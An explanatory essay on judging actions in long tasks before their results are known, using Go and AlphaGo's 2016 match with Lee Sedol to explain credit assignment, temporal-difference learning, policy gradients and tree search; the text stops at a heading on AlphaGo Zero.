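# Delayed Consequences and Feedback in Long Tasks: Judging an Action Before Its Results Are Known, with Go as the Example

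## What makes an action hard to judge before its consequences appear?

In a task made up of a long series of actions, how good each action was depends on what happens afterwards. A file format that a programmer picks on the first day of a project may cause problems that appear only a year later. By then the programmer and several colleagues have made thousands of other choices, and it is hard to tell which one caused the problems. Anyone teaching a person or a machine to do such work must either score an action early, by guessing where it will lead, or score it late, when its effects have mixed with those of many other actions.

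The problem is central to reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error to take actions that earn more reward. Coaches face the same problem when they review a lost match. The evaluator is the person, program or trained model that scores an action. Researchers have long studied the problem in games, partly because progress in games is easy to measure. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a board game has a clear winner and loser at the end.

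### The game of Go

Go is a board game for two players, Black and White, who take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, starting with Black. Stones never move once placed, and each player tries to surround more empty territory than the other. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures and removes an enemy group by filling the last empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass or one resigns. Professional games average about 211 moves, counting both players' moves. The American Go Association's *Concise Rules of Go* (1991) gives White 7½ points to make up for moving second, and the half point rules out a draw. If the players disagree about whether a group could still escape capture, they play on. The rules allow two methods of counting the score, which always produce the same winner. A game of Go therefore has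 exactly one result, which comes at the end and can't reasonably be disputed.

Individual moves in Go are hard to judge when they are played. A stone placed near a corner at move 10 may have no visible effect until move 150, when a fight that began on the far side of the board reaches it. Even losing stones is not a sure sign of a mistake, because a good player will sometimes let a group die to gain something larger elsewhere. There are also too many possible lines of play for anyone to check a move by following each one to its end. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), a paper on predicting Go moves, gives an average of about 250 legal moves per position and a typical game length of 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. These figures imply roughly 10^360 possible lines of play in Go and 10^124 in chess.

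### Delay, attribution and measurement

"Hard to judge" can mean three different things, which people often confuse. Distinguishing them is useful because a solution to one may not help with the others.

The most obvious difficulty is delay. At move 40 of a Go game, nobody knows who will win, so nobody can use the result to judge that move. Waiting until the game ends removes this difficulty completely.

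Even after a task is finished, its result may not show which actions helped. Suppose Black has won a game of Go. The result alone doesn't show whether Black's 40th move helped, made no difference, or was a blunder that White failed to punish, because it is a single bit of information that depends on about a hundred moves by each player. This problem of attribution gets worse the more actions a task contains.

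An action can be hard to judge because the visible result may not be the one that matters. Go does not have this measurement problem, because the goal is to finish with more points and the count shows who did. Someone would have to introduce the problem, for instance by paying a player for every stone captured, since a player can capture many stones and still lose.

Unlike a game of Go, a business has no rule that turns what happened into a score. Leike and colleagues observe that real tasks such as running a company do not come with such a rule, which is called a reward function. The aim exists only in the intentions of the people who want the work done. Advertising shows all three difficulties. Its effects can be delayed, since a customer who sees an advertisement today may buy next month. What the firm can easily count, such as clicks or sales in the following weeks, may also be a poor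 guide to what its owners want, which is presumably profit over years. Clicks also don't count the customer who sees the advertisement online and then walks into a shop.

The effect of an advertising campaign is hard to measure, even with a large experiment. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) examined 25 large field experiments with American retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, yet the median confidence interval on the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An interval of that width can run from a loss of 30 percent to a gain of 70 percent, so a firm could finish a very large experiment without knowing whether the campaign had paid for itself. Experiments are the best case, and firms that do not run them often fall back on last-touch attribution. This method gives all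 the credit for a sale to the last advertisement the customer saw, much like crediting a win in Go to the move just before the opponent resigned. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2019) compared methods of this kind with large randomised trials on Facebook and found that they often overstated the effect by a large margin. They do not account for the fact that people who see an advertisement may already have been more likely to buy.

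Leike and colleagues also mention introducing a new gene into an existing ecosystem, where delayed effects keep people from evaluating the outcome directly. The gene's effects are hard to isolate too, because weather, disease and neighbouring species act on the same populations over the same years, and there is no identical ecosystem without the gene for comparison. Beyond easily recorded changes, such as a fall in the number of one pest, it is unclear what to measure, because there is no agreed score for something like the health of a wetland.

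Go, then, is a clean laboratory for delay and attribution. Success at Go is no evidence that anyone has solved measurement.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard definitions and notation that reinforcement learning researchers use for these matters. A few symbols are enough here.

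The learning system, or agent, takes an action a in a situation s, which in Go is the position on the board. Its policy π is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the next action, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks a in situation s. After each action the agent may receive a reward r, a single number. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, such as one game of Go. The horizon is the number of steps, or the amount of time, between an action and the last consequence that counts. For the opening move of an average professional game, it is about 210 moves.

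The return is the total reward that the agent collects from step t to the final step T:

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)·r(T)

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 1, all rewards count in full, and at γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so an agent learning Go would learn nothing about any move but the last. At γ = 0.99, a reward 200 steps away keeps only 13 percent of its weight. Discounting is useful in tasks that never end, where the undiscounted sum of rewards could grow without limit. Because a game of Go ends and a late win is worth as much as an early one, γ = 1 is the natural choice. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, the return from any point in the game is then either 1 or 0.

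The value of a situation is the return that one can expect if a given policy acts from there on. The value of an action is defined in the same way, except that the agent takes that action first:

v(s) = E[ G(t) | situation s ]

q(s, a) = E[ G(t) | situation s, action a ]

Here E stands for the average over everything that might happen next. The advantage of an action is the difference between the two:

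A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s)

An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same situation. In Go, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a value is the probability of winning. If a policy wins 50 percent of its games from some position and 52 percent after a particular move there, the advantage of that move is 0.02.

The value of a position or a move depends on the policy used to play the rest of the game. A beginner may have little chance of winning from a position that a professional would win nine times in ten, because the beginner will not find the moves that make it good. Nobody can observe this value directly. An evaluator observes only a return, which in Go is a single win or loss, while the value is the average return over many games, nearly all of which are never played.

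### Minsky's question

In 1961, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, raised the problem of how a learning machine should divide the credit for a success among the decisions that led to it. He began with tasks that have a definite test of success, such as winning at chess or checkers. Pignatelli and colleagues quote him as writing that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later result is called the credit assignment problem.

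Minsky argued that if a task involves a million decisions, each can take a millionth of the credit only in special cases, where the decisions are independent enough of one another. Machines built on that assumption, he said, are correspondingly weak at solving problems. In Go, equal shares would give the winner's worst blunder as much credit as the move that won the game, and would blame the loser's best move as much as the worst. Minsky also cited Allen Newell, another pioneer of the field, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" for a whole game carried enough information to permit any learning in a reasonable time. Newell wanted to break the task into subgoals and reinforce those.

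Later researchers agree on what Minsky was asking but have found it surprisingly hard to define credit. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate one difficulty with a toy problem in which an agent's choice at a fork determines whether it will reach the square with the reward. Nothing it does afterwards affects the outcome, so every later action is optimal because no alternative would have done better, but none deserves credit for the success. The advantage is correctly zero for each of these later actions, since all the actions available after the fork have the same expected return.

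It is harder to decide whether credit should mean causal influence or statistical association. Causal knowledge holds up better when circumstances change, but it is difficult to extract from a record of what happened. Action values such as q are easier to learn but less reliable under such changes. Pignatelli and colleagues define the problem broadly, as estimating the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. This is difficult mainly because the experience is finite.

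### How many games does it take to judge one move?

Suppose a player has two candidate moves in an even position. One leaves the chance of winning at 50 percent and the other raises it to 52. To find out from results alone which is better, one could play the position out many times with each move and compare the win rates. But each game is close to a coin toss, and the two win rates will wander by chance. The number of games needed with each move follows from a standard formula:

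n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48] ÷ (0.52 − 0.50)²

n = 7.85 × 0.4996 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 9,800

The 1.960 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, which is the chance of wrongly finding a difference if the moves were equally good. The 0.842 corresponds to 80 percent power, which is the chance of detecting the real difference. The square brackets contain the variance of a single win-or-loss result under each move, and the divisor is the square of the gap between the two moves' win probabilities.

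So the comparison takes about 9,800 games with each move, or 19,600 in all. At three hours a game, that is more than six and a half years of nonstop play. Neither player could improve or tire during that time, because either would change the policy and therefore the values being tested. In ordinary play, the same middle-game position is unlikely to come up twice.

Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, large errors show up in the results after far fewer games than small ones. Detecting a move that raises the chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent takes about 385 games per alternative, while detecting one that raises it from 50 to 51 percent takes about 39,000.

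The result of a single game is very weak evidence of whether the player chose the better move. Suppose an evaluator knows that the player chose one of the two moves, but not which, and then learns that the player won. The probability that it was the better move rises from 50 percent to 0.52 ÷ (0.52 + 0.50), or about 51 percent. A loss lowers it to about 49 percent. An evaluator who praises the move because the player won is responding almost entirely to the other moves in the game. Even after a hundred games with each alternative, the worse move would come out ahead more than a third of the time.

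The same reasoning explains the wide intervals in advertising. The difficulty depends on how large the random variation is relative to the effect. In the Go example the ratio is 25 to 1 (a standard deviation of 0.5 against a gap of 0.02). Lewis and Rao report that the standard deviation of individual customers' sales is commonly ten times the average, so for a campaign that raises sales by 2 percent the ratio is 500 to 1, and the formula gives about 3.9 million people in each group. In an earlier version of their paper, Lewis and Rao (2013) calculated that an informative experiment typically needs more than ten million person-weeks of data.

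An evaluator who cannot collect results on this scale has to get the information elsewhere. A computer can play out one position thousands of times or pool the results of many similar positions. A human expert reads ahead along a few lines of play and relies on experience for the rest. Either way, the evaluator judges the move by an estimate of its value. Even the best-qualified people can get these estimates badly wrong, as happened in 2016 with move 37 of a game by the Go program AlphaGo.

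## Why could experts not judge AlphaGo's move 37 when it was played?

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's research company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles. Each side had two hours per game, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds. AlphaGo won the match four games to one.

Most professionals had expected Lee to win. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 the previous October, but experts had found errors in its play. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, a retelling for Go players, reports that Lee's only doubt was whether he would win 5–0 or 4–1. So when AlphaGo played a strange move in the second game, a mistake was the natural explanation.

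### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

AlphaGo had Black in that game, on 10 March. It played move 37 at P10, about halfway up the right side of the board and on the fifth line from the edge. The stone was diagonally next to the one Lee had just placed at Q11, on the fourth line. Go players call this a shoulder hit, a move made diagonally above an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press that stone down towards the edge.

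Go players learn from an early age to make a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line, as David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, explained in an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The defender usually extends along the side and takes territory, while the attacker gets a row of stones facing the centre. A defender's stone on the third line encloses two points between itself and the edge, and a stone on the fourth line encloses three. A shoulder hit on the fifth line therefore seems to give the defender 50% more territory in exchange for influence over the centre, which may or may not turn into points later.

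Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank (9-dan), was commentating live in English. He put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently thinking that someone had relayed the move wrongly. Silver remembers other players suspecting the same thing. A participant in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread about the match, had seen comments that a move had made the Chinese champion Gu Li and other professionals laugh, but wasn't sure that it was this move.

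The people who had built AlphaGo could not judge the move either. In DeepMind's London office, Lucas Baker was explaining the game to colleagues and paused when the move appeared. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, told Dharna and colleagues that the group spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan was or could be.

Experts soon began to view the move more favorably. Redmond called it "creative" and "unique", and An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, called it "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit". These words describe how unusual the move was, not whether it was good. Fan Hui, whom DeepMind had hired after his defeat, went further. According to *Neuron Makers*, he said that it was not a human move, that he had never seen a person play it, and that it was beautiful. He had already played hundreds of games against the program, so he probably had more experience with such moves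 than any other expert.

Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. He later explained that he had thought the program worked by calculating probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, quotes this explanation in her notes on the match, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026).

### What "1 in 10,000" measured

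When DeepMind's engineers looked into the program, they found an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the move. Dean explains that this was the chance that a strong player would choose P10, as estimated by a network trained to imitate about 30 million moves by such players on an online server. A different network estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning. The 1 in 10,000 figure therefore adds little information beyond the experts' surprise, since both reflect how rarely people play such a move.

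KataGo is a later and stronger program that anyone can download. David Wu, its main developer, reports that a recent KataGo network assigns P10 a probability of about 25 percent before any reading ahead, some 2,500 times the earlier figure. The earlier figure is an estimate of how likely a person would be to play the move, while KataGo's is an estimate of how likely its own search is to prefer it, based on millions of games that KataGo played against itself.

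Wu's account also explains why the commentators couldn't judge the move by reading ahead. In a sharp fight, a professional can follow the forced replies until one side's stones die. Move 37 started no such fight. Its likely continuations were easy to see, but it was hard to judge whether the resulting shapes would be good over the next 50 to 100 moves. Reading ahead led to new positions that were as hard to judge as the first. Professionals judge such positions by a feel for similar ones, built up over thousands of games, and hardly any of those games contained a shoulder hit of this kind.

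### Nobody could agree on who was ahead

The experts also had trouble with the simpler question of who was winning. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said after the game that AlphaGo had been confident from about the midway point. The American Go E-Journal reported that the professional commentators could not tell at that stage which player was ahead.

The experts still disagreed after the game. An Younggil thought that control had passed back and forth several times before the endgame. Lee said he had never felt he was leading, according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016). The same forum thread reported that another 9-dan commentator, Myungwan Kim, said around move 150 that Lee had made no mistakes, apart perhaps from one missed chance at the top of the board. If that was right, Lee was losing even though his moves were nearly as good as AlphaGo's,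 and nobody could identify where he had fallen behind. He resigned after move 211, a few points behind.

This uncertainty kept experts from judging any single move. An expert whose estimate of the chance of winning may be wrong by ten percentage points in either direction can't detect a move that raises or lowers that chance by two points.

Experts also had no independent authority to consult. Ken Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess engines, asked in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* who, apart from AlphaGo, could check the human commentators' opinions. The American Go E-Journal reported that DeepMind released AlphaGo's own assessments of the games that September, with commentaries by Fan Hui, Gu Li and another 9-dan professional, Zhou Ruiyang. But AlphaGo's assessments were not an independent check, because AlphaGo was evaluating its own moves.

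### Why move 167 looked like a mistake

Late in the same game, commentators took AlphaGo's move 167 for a blatant error because it seemed to give Lee a fighting chance when a firmer move was available. They were probably judging it by the wrong standard.

DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Suppose that one move has an 80 percent chance of leading to a 20-point win, and another has a 99 percent chance of leading to a 1½-point win. AlphaGo will play the second. A commentator who counts points sees the program give up 18½ points, but over a hundred such games, the first move would lose about 20 games and the second about one.

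Professionals have good reasons to judge a position by counting points. They can see territory on the board but not the probability of winning, and a bigger lead usually protects a human player against later mistakes. Between people, the margin is a fair guide to the chance of winning. It becomes a poor guide when one player is well ahead and will give up almost any number of points for a little more safety. An Younggil suggested afterwards that an AlphaGo move that looked slack might be better viewed as "a declaration of victory".

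Slack moves result from a program's goal and are not a general sign of strong play. KataGo, which Wu developed at the trading firm Jane Street, also tries to maximise its score as a secondary aim, according to the firm's post *Updates and a New Run*. An engine like this may rate a move such as 167 lower for losing points, even if the move did not reduce AlphaGo's chance of winning, which was all AlphaGo had been trained to maximise. An evaluator can therefore misjudge a move, even in a game as well defined as Go, by assuming a slightly different goal from the player's.

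### Lee's wedge in game 4

Lee also lost the third game, and with it the match. He played White in the fourth game, on 13 March. According to Go Magic, AlphaGo was about ten points ahead in the middle of the game. At move 78 Lee played a wedge, a stone placed directly between two enemy stones. AlphaGo responded incorrectly at move 79, made several more poor moves, and resigned after move 180.

Gu Li immediately praised Lee's move as divine. Silver's team cancelled the next day's sightseeing to look for a bug in the program but found none. Ioannis Antonoglou, a member of the team, told IT Brew (2025) that Lee's move had caused the problem.

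The wedge should nevertheless have failed. Within hours of the game, a participant in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016) noted that Myungwan Kim and Hajin Lee, the professionals commentating for the American Go Association, had found no way to make it work if Black answered correctly. Go Magic reports that later analysis with much stronger engines also showed Black still winning by a comfortable margin after the wedge.

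Move 78 won the game even though correct replies would have defeated it, which makes it a useful test of what "a good move" means. A player who is ten points behind this late loses to perfect play whatever he does, so if moves are judged against perfect replies, all of his have the same value, zero. Lee needed a move that AlphaGo in particular would answer badly, and he found one. A move's value therefore depends on the opponent as well as on the player who makes it. The wedge was excellent against the March 2016 version of AlphaGo but would probably have lost against a current engine.

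Lee Sedol could not have known that AlphaGo would respond badly to his wedge. The move created complications that were hard to calculate, and it was sensible to seek them because a quiet game meant certain defeat. We cannot tell from the result how much of his success was insight and how much was luck.

### What later engines say about move 37

Go engines rate move 37 higher than the wedge, but not as highly as its reputation would suggest. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), published by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, found that KataGo would have played one other exchange of moves first and then the same shoulder hit. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, compared move 37 (P10) with the three alternatives that KataGo ranked highest: E12, G4 and D12. AlphaGo later played all three, at moves 61, 41 and 89 respectively. This suggests that P10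 was one of several worthwhile moves available, but it doesn't prove that the order was unimportant, because the position had changed by then.

In Wu's reading of the engine's evaluations, the estimate of who is winning changes little at move 37 or over the next two or three moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good. In reinforcement learning terms, the move's advantage was close to zero compared with the best alternatives, but much larger compared with a typical amateur's choice.

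KataGo can be wrong, but it is a better judge of a move than anyone who was commentating in 2016. The game designer Frank Lantz describes a three-game match in 2026 in which it gave the South Korean professional Shin Jinseo, one of the world's best players, a two-stone handicap and still won the first game, though it lost the other two. According to Wu, engines are strongest in smooth positions with many reasonable trade-offs and weakest in long tactical sequences where one error is fatal. Move 37 was played in a smooth position, so there is good reason to trust KataGo's evaluation of it. Engines are less reliable in the kind of tactical fighting around move 78, but two professionals independently reached the same verdict on that move on the day, which supports the engines' evaluation.

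The commentators who took move 37 for a slip were wrong. They correctly noticed that it broke with human practice, and they treated this as a sign that it was bad. That inference is often reasonable when both players are human, but it is much weaker when the player has learned from millions of games that no human has seen.

Trusting a computer's strange moves would be no safer than distrusting them. People remember move 37 because the experts misjudged it, and they tend to forget the odd computer moves that professionals rightly condemned. A viewer who decided after game 2 to trust AlphaGo's strange moves would have been wrong three days later, when the moves it played after Lee's wedge were as bad as they looked.

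### Did the rest of the game prove the move right?

In the popular version of the story, the rest of the game showed that move 37 was good. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that the move "proved to be decisive", and that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Silver has also said that the pattern it made in the middle of the board eventually won the game.

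Move 37 certainly helped AlphaGo. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, written on the day of the game, says that it made sense of two earlier moves, 15 and 29, and that AlphaGo ended up with about 10 points of territory in that area. Regan traces its effect on the right side, where Lee did not make the expected extension to Q10 because he felt he had to protect the area above with P11. In the closing phase, AlphaGo pushed him back two more lines towards the edge.

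The later usefulness of the stone at P10 is weak evidence that the move was decisive, because AlphaGo chose every later move with that stone already on the board. Had it played G4 instead, its later moves would have made use of that stone, and admirers might have thought it was in exactly the right place too. To call P10 decisive, one would have to show that AlphaGo would have done noticeably worse with another good move. KataGo's nearly flat evaluation suggests that it would not have.

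Regan reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He writes that P10 did not win the game, since expert commentators had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, although AlphaGo's own estimate reportedly showed it with a steady advantage. He thinks the damage was psychological. Lee spent about a tenth of his two hours thinking about his reply, and he played the last quarter of the game in one-minute periods, where he seemed to make mistakes for lack of time. If so, the move helped partly because it was startling, and an equally startling move that did not weaken AlphaGo's position might have helped as much.

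The win alone is also weak evidence that the move was good, because 174 more moves followed. AlphaGo won three other games of the match without a comparable move, so it would probably have won this one anyway. Suppose an observer thinks the move was equally likely to have kept AlphaGo's chance of winning at 80 percent or to have been a serious mistake that cut it to 70 percent. By the arithmetic used earlier for the two candidate moves, the win raises the probability that the move was sound only from 50 to 53 percent.

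If move 37 had been a mistake that lowered AlphaGo's chance of winning by ten percentage points, AlphaGo would usually have won anyway, and people would still have called the move brilliant. The evidence that the move was good comes from engine analysis, which draws on a vast number of games. AlphaGo's designers had faced the same problem in training, where each game yielded a single win or loss. They dealt with it by having the program play itself millions of times.

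## How do Go programs learn which moves were good from the final result alone?

A Go program in training gets one number per game, for a win or a loss, and must use it to improve its choice of a hundred or so moves. One approach directly makes the winner's moves more likely. Another teaches the program to estimate who is winning, so that it can choose moves that lead to better positions. AlphaGo combined the two. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the direct approach, which learns little from each game.

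### Reinforcing every move of a won game

The direct approach makes every move of a won game more likely and every move of a lost game less likely. Researchers call it a policy gradient, and its simplest version is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, applied it to a network that already imitated strong human players. The network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from learning tricks that work against only one opponent. After each game, the training program changed the network's parameters θ a little for every move:

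Δθ ∝ z · ∂ log π(a|s) / ∂θ

Here *z* is the result for the player who made the move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The other factor is the direction of change that makes move *a* more likely in position *s*. All of a player's moves therefore get equal credit or blame. Minsky thought dividing credit equally would work only in special cases.

The method works anyway, because undeserved credit and blame mostly cancel out over many games. Of the two candidate moves from earlier, one wins 52 percent of the time and the other 50. The better move gets an average push of 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 per game, and the other gets an average of zero. Over n games, the better move's average pushes add up to 0.04 × n, while the random part, from pushes of size 1 in either direction, grows only to about √n. The two are equal at 625 games, and after that the useful part is larger.

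Every game gives weak evidence about all of its moves at once, and what the network learns in one position carries over to similar ones, so training does not need a separate set of games for each pair of moves. DeepMind ran 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, in one day. The resulting network won more than 80 percent of its games against the network it had started from. Without reading ahead, it also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

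Even so, this method learns little from each game. Eric Jang, an AI researcher who has rebuilt a Go program of this kind, gave an example in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Suppose two equally strong programs play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one of them wins 51, 50 by luck and one because of a move better than its usual play. A learner that imitates the winner of every game then has one useful example among about 30,000 moves.

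Subtracting a baseline removes some of the noise. The rule becomes:

Δθ ∝ (z − v(s)) · ∂ log π(a|s) / ∂θ

If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a position from which a player wins 81 percent of games has a value v(s) of 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. When this value is subtracted as a baseline from the game's result z, a win counts only 0.38, because it was likely anyway, while a loss counts −1.62. The difference z − v(s) is a crude estimate of the move's advantage, based on a single game. Subtracting the baseline removes the part of the result that was predictable before the move, but the luck of all the later moves remains. In AlphaGo's training, the baseline gave only a small improvement.

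### Correcting each estimate by the next one

A baseline requires an estimate of each position's value, and temporal-difference (TD) learning is a way to learn such estimates without waiting for the result. Suppose that on Monday a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 50 percent, and on Tuesday raises it to 75 percent. TD learning raises the estimate for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast exists, whereas the usual method waits until Saturday and then corrects both forecasts. The example comes from *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988), which gave the method its general form.

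Let V(s) be the program's current estimate of a position's value, s′ the next position, and α a step size between 0 and 1. The TD rule is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [ r + γ·V(s′) − V(s) ]

In Go there is no reward before the end and γ is 1, so each position's value simply moves part of the way towards the value of the next position. Only the last position's value moves towards the result z. The alternative, which researchers call the Monte Carlo rule, moves every position's value towards z:

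V(s) ← V(s) + α · [ z − V(s) ]

The temporal difference (TD) rule follows from the definition of value. On average, a position is worth the next reward plus the value of the next position. *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods* (2001) turns this into a learning rule with two substitutions. It uses one observed move in place of the average over everything that might have happened, and the program's own estimate of the next position in place of its unknown true value. The first substitution adds noise, and the second adds bias whenever the estimate is wrong.

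Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program already compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier evaluation. Sutton proved that for a simple class of problems the estimates converge, on average, to the right values. The best-known early success was Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, which learned by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level, according to Silver and colleagues. In Go, similar programs played like weak amateurs, and only on small boards.

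An estimate can teach more than the actual result. Sutton imagines a player who reaches an unfamiliar position, then one that has led to a loss 90 percent of the time, and then wins anyway. The win makes the unfamiliar position look excellent, but it is better to conclude that the position is bad, because it led to a bad position and the luck came later. This reasoning fails if the bad position always leads to a win when it follows the unfamiliar one. That would be strange in Go, where the rest of the game depends almost entirely on the stones on the board, but it can happen when a network fails to distinguish two positions that look alike.

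Choosing between the rules means trading bias against variance. The final result is right on average even when the program's estimates are poor, but in an even position it is as random as a coin toss. The next position's estimate is a much steadier target because it usually differs from the current one by only a few percentage points. If that estimate is wrong, however, the TD rule spreads the error to earlier positions.

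Sutton also defined a range of methods between these extremes, called TD(λ). When the estimate changes, TD(λ) also corrects the estimates for earlier positions, giving a position k steps back a weight of λ^k. At λ = 0 this is the TD rule above, and at λ = 1 it amounts to learning from the result alone. He tested the range on a random walk, where a walker starts in the middle of five squares and steps left or right at random until it leaves at one end. The learner had to estimate the chance of leaving on the right from each square, given only ten walks. λ = 0 gave the smallest error when the learner could go over the same ten walks repeatedly, while a value near 0.3 did best when it saw them only once. Learning from the result alone gave the largest error in both cases.

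### Two games worked by hand

Suppose a program passes through the same three positions, A, B and C, in two games, and wins the first but loses the second. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Each position's value starts at 0.5. The step size α is also 0.5, far larger than in practice, to make the changes easy to see.

Under the Monte Carlo rule, the win moves every value to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. The loss then moves every value to 0.75 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.75) = 0.375.

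Under the TD rule, the values of A and B don't change in the first game, because the position after each of them also has a value of 0.5. Only C's value rises towards the win, to 0.75. In the second game, A's value again doesn't change. B's value rises towards C's new value, to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.625, and C's value falls towards the loss, to 0.375.

| Position | Start | Monte Carlo, after the win | Monte Carlo, after the loss | TD, after the win | TD, after the loss |
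|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

The Monte Carlo values all swing together because the three positions share one result. The TD values move less, but B's value rises during a game that the program loses. The program updated B when it reached C, before the game ended, and C looked good after the first game.

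The TD rule is also slow to carry a result back to earlier positions. The first game's win would not affect A's value until a third game, when it would change to 0.5625. If a program stored a separate value for every position, the result of a 211-move game would need about 211 repetitions to reach the opening. When the learner can wait until the end of the game, Sutton suggests updating the last position first and working backwards. After the first game, the values would then be 0.75 for C, 0.625 for B and 0.5625 for A.

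In return, the TD rule makes better use of positions that many games share. If a thousand other games had reached C by different routes, C's value would reflect all of them, and the TD rule would use it to update B's value the next time a game went from B to C. The Monte Carlo rule would update B's value using only the games that passed through B.

### AlphaGo's value network

No program can store a value for every Go position, so AlphaGo used a neural network that takes in a position and outputs one number, its estimate of the game's result. DeepMind trained the network by the Monte Carlo rule, adjusting its parameters to shrink the squared difference between the estimate and the actual result, z.

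Silver and colleagues first trained the network on complete games by strong amateurs from an online server, but it did poorly on new games, with a mean squared error of 0.37 compared with 0.19 on the games it had trained on. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network could lower its error by memorising who had won each game. The 29.4 million positions in the collection came from only 160,000 games, so there were only 160,000 results to learn from.

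For the second attempt, DeepMind generated more than 30 million new games. In each game, the human-imitating network played the opening moves up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one random legal move, for variety, and the network trained by REINFORCE played both sides to the end. Only the position after the random move went into the training set, along with the game's result. This time the errors were 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

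The two data sets contain different kinds of games, so the drop in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 does not measure the benefit exactly. Better evidence is that the gap between training and test error almost vanished. DeepMind needed about one whole game for every example, which is practical only where games take very little effort to generate.

The network learned the value of a position when the REINFORCE-trained network plays both sides, which isn't the same as its value under perfect play. The version that beat Lee Sedol learned from stronger games. According to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, DeepMind trained that version's value network on fast games that the full AlphaGo program played against itself, and repeated this step several times.

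### Looking ahead instead of waiting

A value network judges a position at a glance. AlphaGo improved on that judgement with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position before choosing a move. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √( Σ N(s, b) ) ÷ ( 1 + N(s, a) )

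Q is the average evaluation of earlier simulations that went through move a, N(s, a) is the number of those simulations, and the sum is the number of simulations through all moves b in that position. P is the probability that the policy network gives the move before any search, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for plausible moves that the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the choice comes to depend mostly on Q.

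When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network estimates its value, and a much cruder policy, which needs two millionths of a second per move, plays the game out to the end. AlphaGo averages the two results and uses the average to update Q for every move on the path. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits, because a few lucky simulations distort the visit count less than they distort Q.

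Search addresses both the delay before the result is known and the problem of working out which moves affected it. The result of a real game gives evidence only about the moves the players chose, whereas a search compares several moves from the same position, most of which are never played. This is the comparison described in the first section, where candidate moves are tried repeatedly from one position, except that AlphaGo stops most of the games early and estimates the result.

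Silver and colleagues used Elo ratings to measure what each part contributed. On this scale, a lead of 230 points means winning about 79 percent of games. The policy network playing alone rated 1,517. Search with only the value network reached 2,177, search with only the fast playouts reached 2,416, and search with both reached 2,890. Silver and colleagues note that the combination resembles TD(λ). The value network's estimate is steady but may be biased, while a playout ends in a real result but is noisy and comes from weak play.

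REINFORCE mattered less than its success against Pachi suggests. AlphaGo's search worked better when P came from the network trained to imitate humans than when it came from the stronger network trained on results. This is probably because human players choose a wider variety of promising moves, while the stronger network had learned to concentrate on a single best one.

### How AlphaGo Zero joins search and result

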